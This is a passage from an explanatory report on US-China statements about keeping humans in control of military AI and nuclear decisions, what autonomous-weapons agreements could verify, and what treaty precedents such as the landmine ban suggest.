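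The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks, though on narrower subjects. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the two presidents, meeting in Lima in November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the two countries' first agreement involving both AI and nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and includes no way to check compliance, and Russia has made no such commitment.

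Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least in the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency was vaguer, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

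Even Bessent's version would not restrict most autonomous weapons. A general could personally approve an invasion and then release thousands of drones that choose their own targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said what counts as a major action, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

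Still, both leaders were willing to discuss the subject during a period of intense rivalry. In Geneva that week, American diplomats cited the understanding while declining to accept a binding treaty. A modest bilateral agreement can therefore be used to argue against a stronger multilateral one.

### What an agreement could check

Inspecting a drone's software is difficult for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give, but some limits don't require it. The table gives a rough idea of what a foreign government could check under five kinds of agreement.

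| Possible limit | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any nuclear strike | Almost nothing before a crisis | Whether software leaves that person a real choice |
| A person approves every major operation | Records afterwards, if the other side shares them | Attacks by individual drones |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Wreckage and video from attacks | Software that nobody has used yet |
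| A cap on large uncrewed aircraft and ships | Numbers and bases, from satellites | How much the machines decide for themselves |
| Shared standards for testing and legal review | Published rules and joint visits | Secret programmes and waivers |

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the third limit, along with a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot predict. Investigators could enforce the limit only after an attack, and they would need the weapon to have kept a record of what it detected and why it fired. Keeping such a record is called traceability. By removing that word from the experts' report, governments made a future agreement harder to check.

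Supporters of a treaty have a good precedent in the same convention. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argues that states have now identified the elements of a treaty on autonomous weapons and could negotiate it in a year. Seventy of the convention's 128 members support starting negotiations. But blinding lasers had limited military use, so armies lost little by giving them up. Autonomy is much harder to give up in a war like the one in Ukraine, where jamming gives both sides a reason to want it.

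States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, without needing consensus. Governments banned anti-personnel landmines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers want states to prepare to take this route again. The main objection is that a ban would be of little use if the countries making the weapons stayed out, as diplomats said in News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had kept its mines.

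That treaty still reduced the use and trade of landmines for many years, even among countries that never signed it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage companies from selling them to small states and armed groups. It would do much less to prevent a technological surprise from China or Russia, which is the danger that most concerns DARPA.

The most promising limits for preventing an accidental war are ones each side would want even if the other cheated. A Chinese leadership that dislikes delegating authority has its own reasons to keep machines under control, and no American commander wants a swarm that cannot be recalled. Agreements on testing, warning each other about accidents and keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces would require little trust. They would make an accidental war less likely but would not stop either side from building the weapons.

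A limit on the weapons themselves would require much more trust, and the Soviet germ programme shows what can happen when nobody can check compliance. Talks are therefore not yet a substitute for preparing against a rival's autonomous weapons. The United States is partly responsible for this, because it helped to remove development from the experts' report and voted against negotiating rules. Its officials cannot fairly blame only China and Russia for the lack of an agreement. The experts have until 2028 to produce a text, and by then the Pentagon expects its Autonomous Warfare Command to have been running for about a year.
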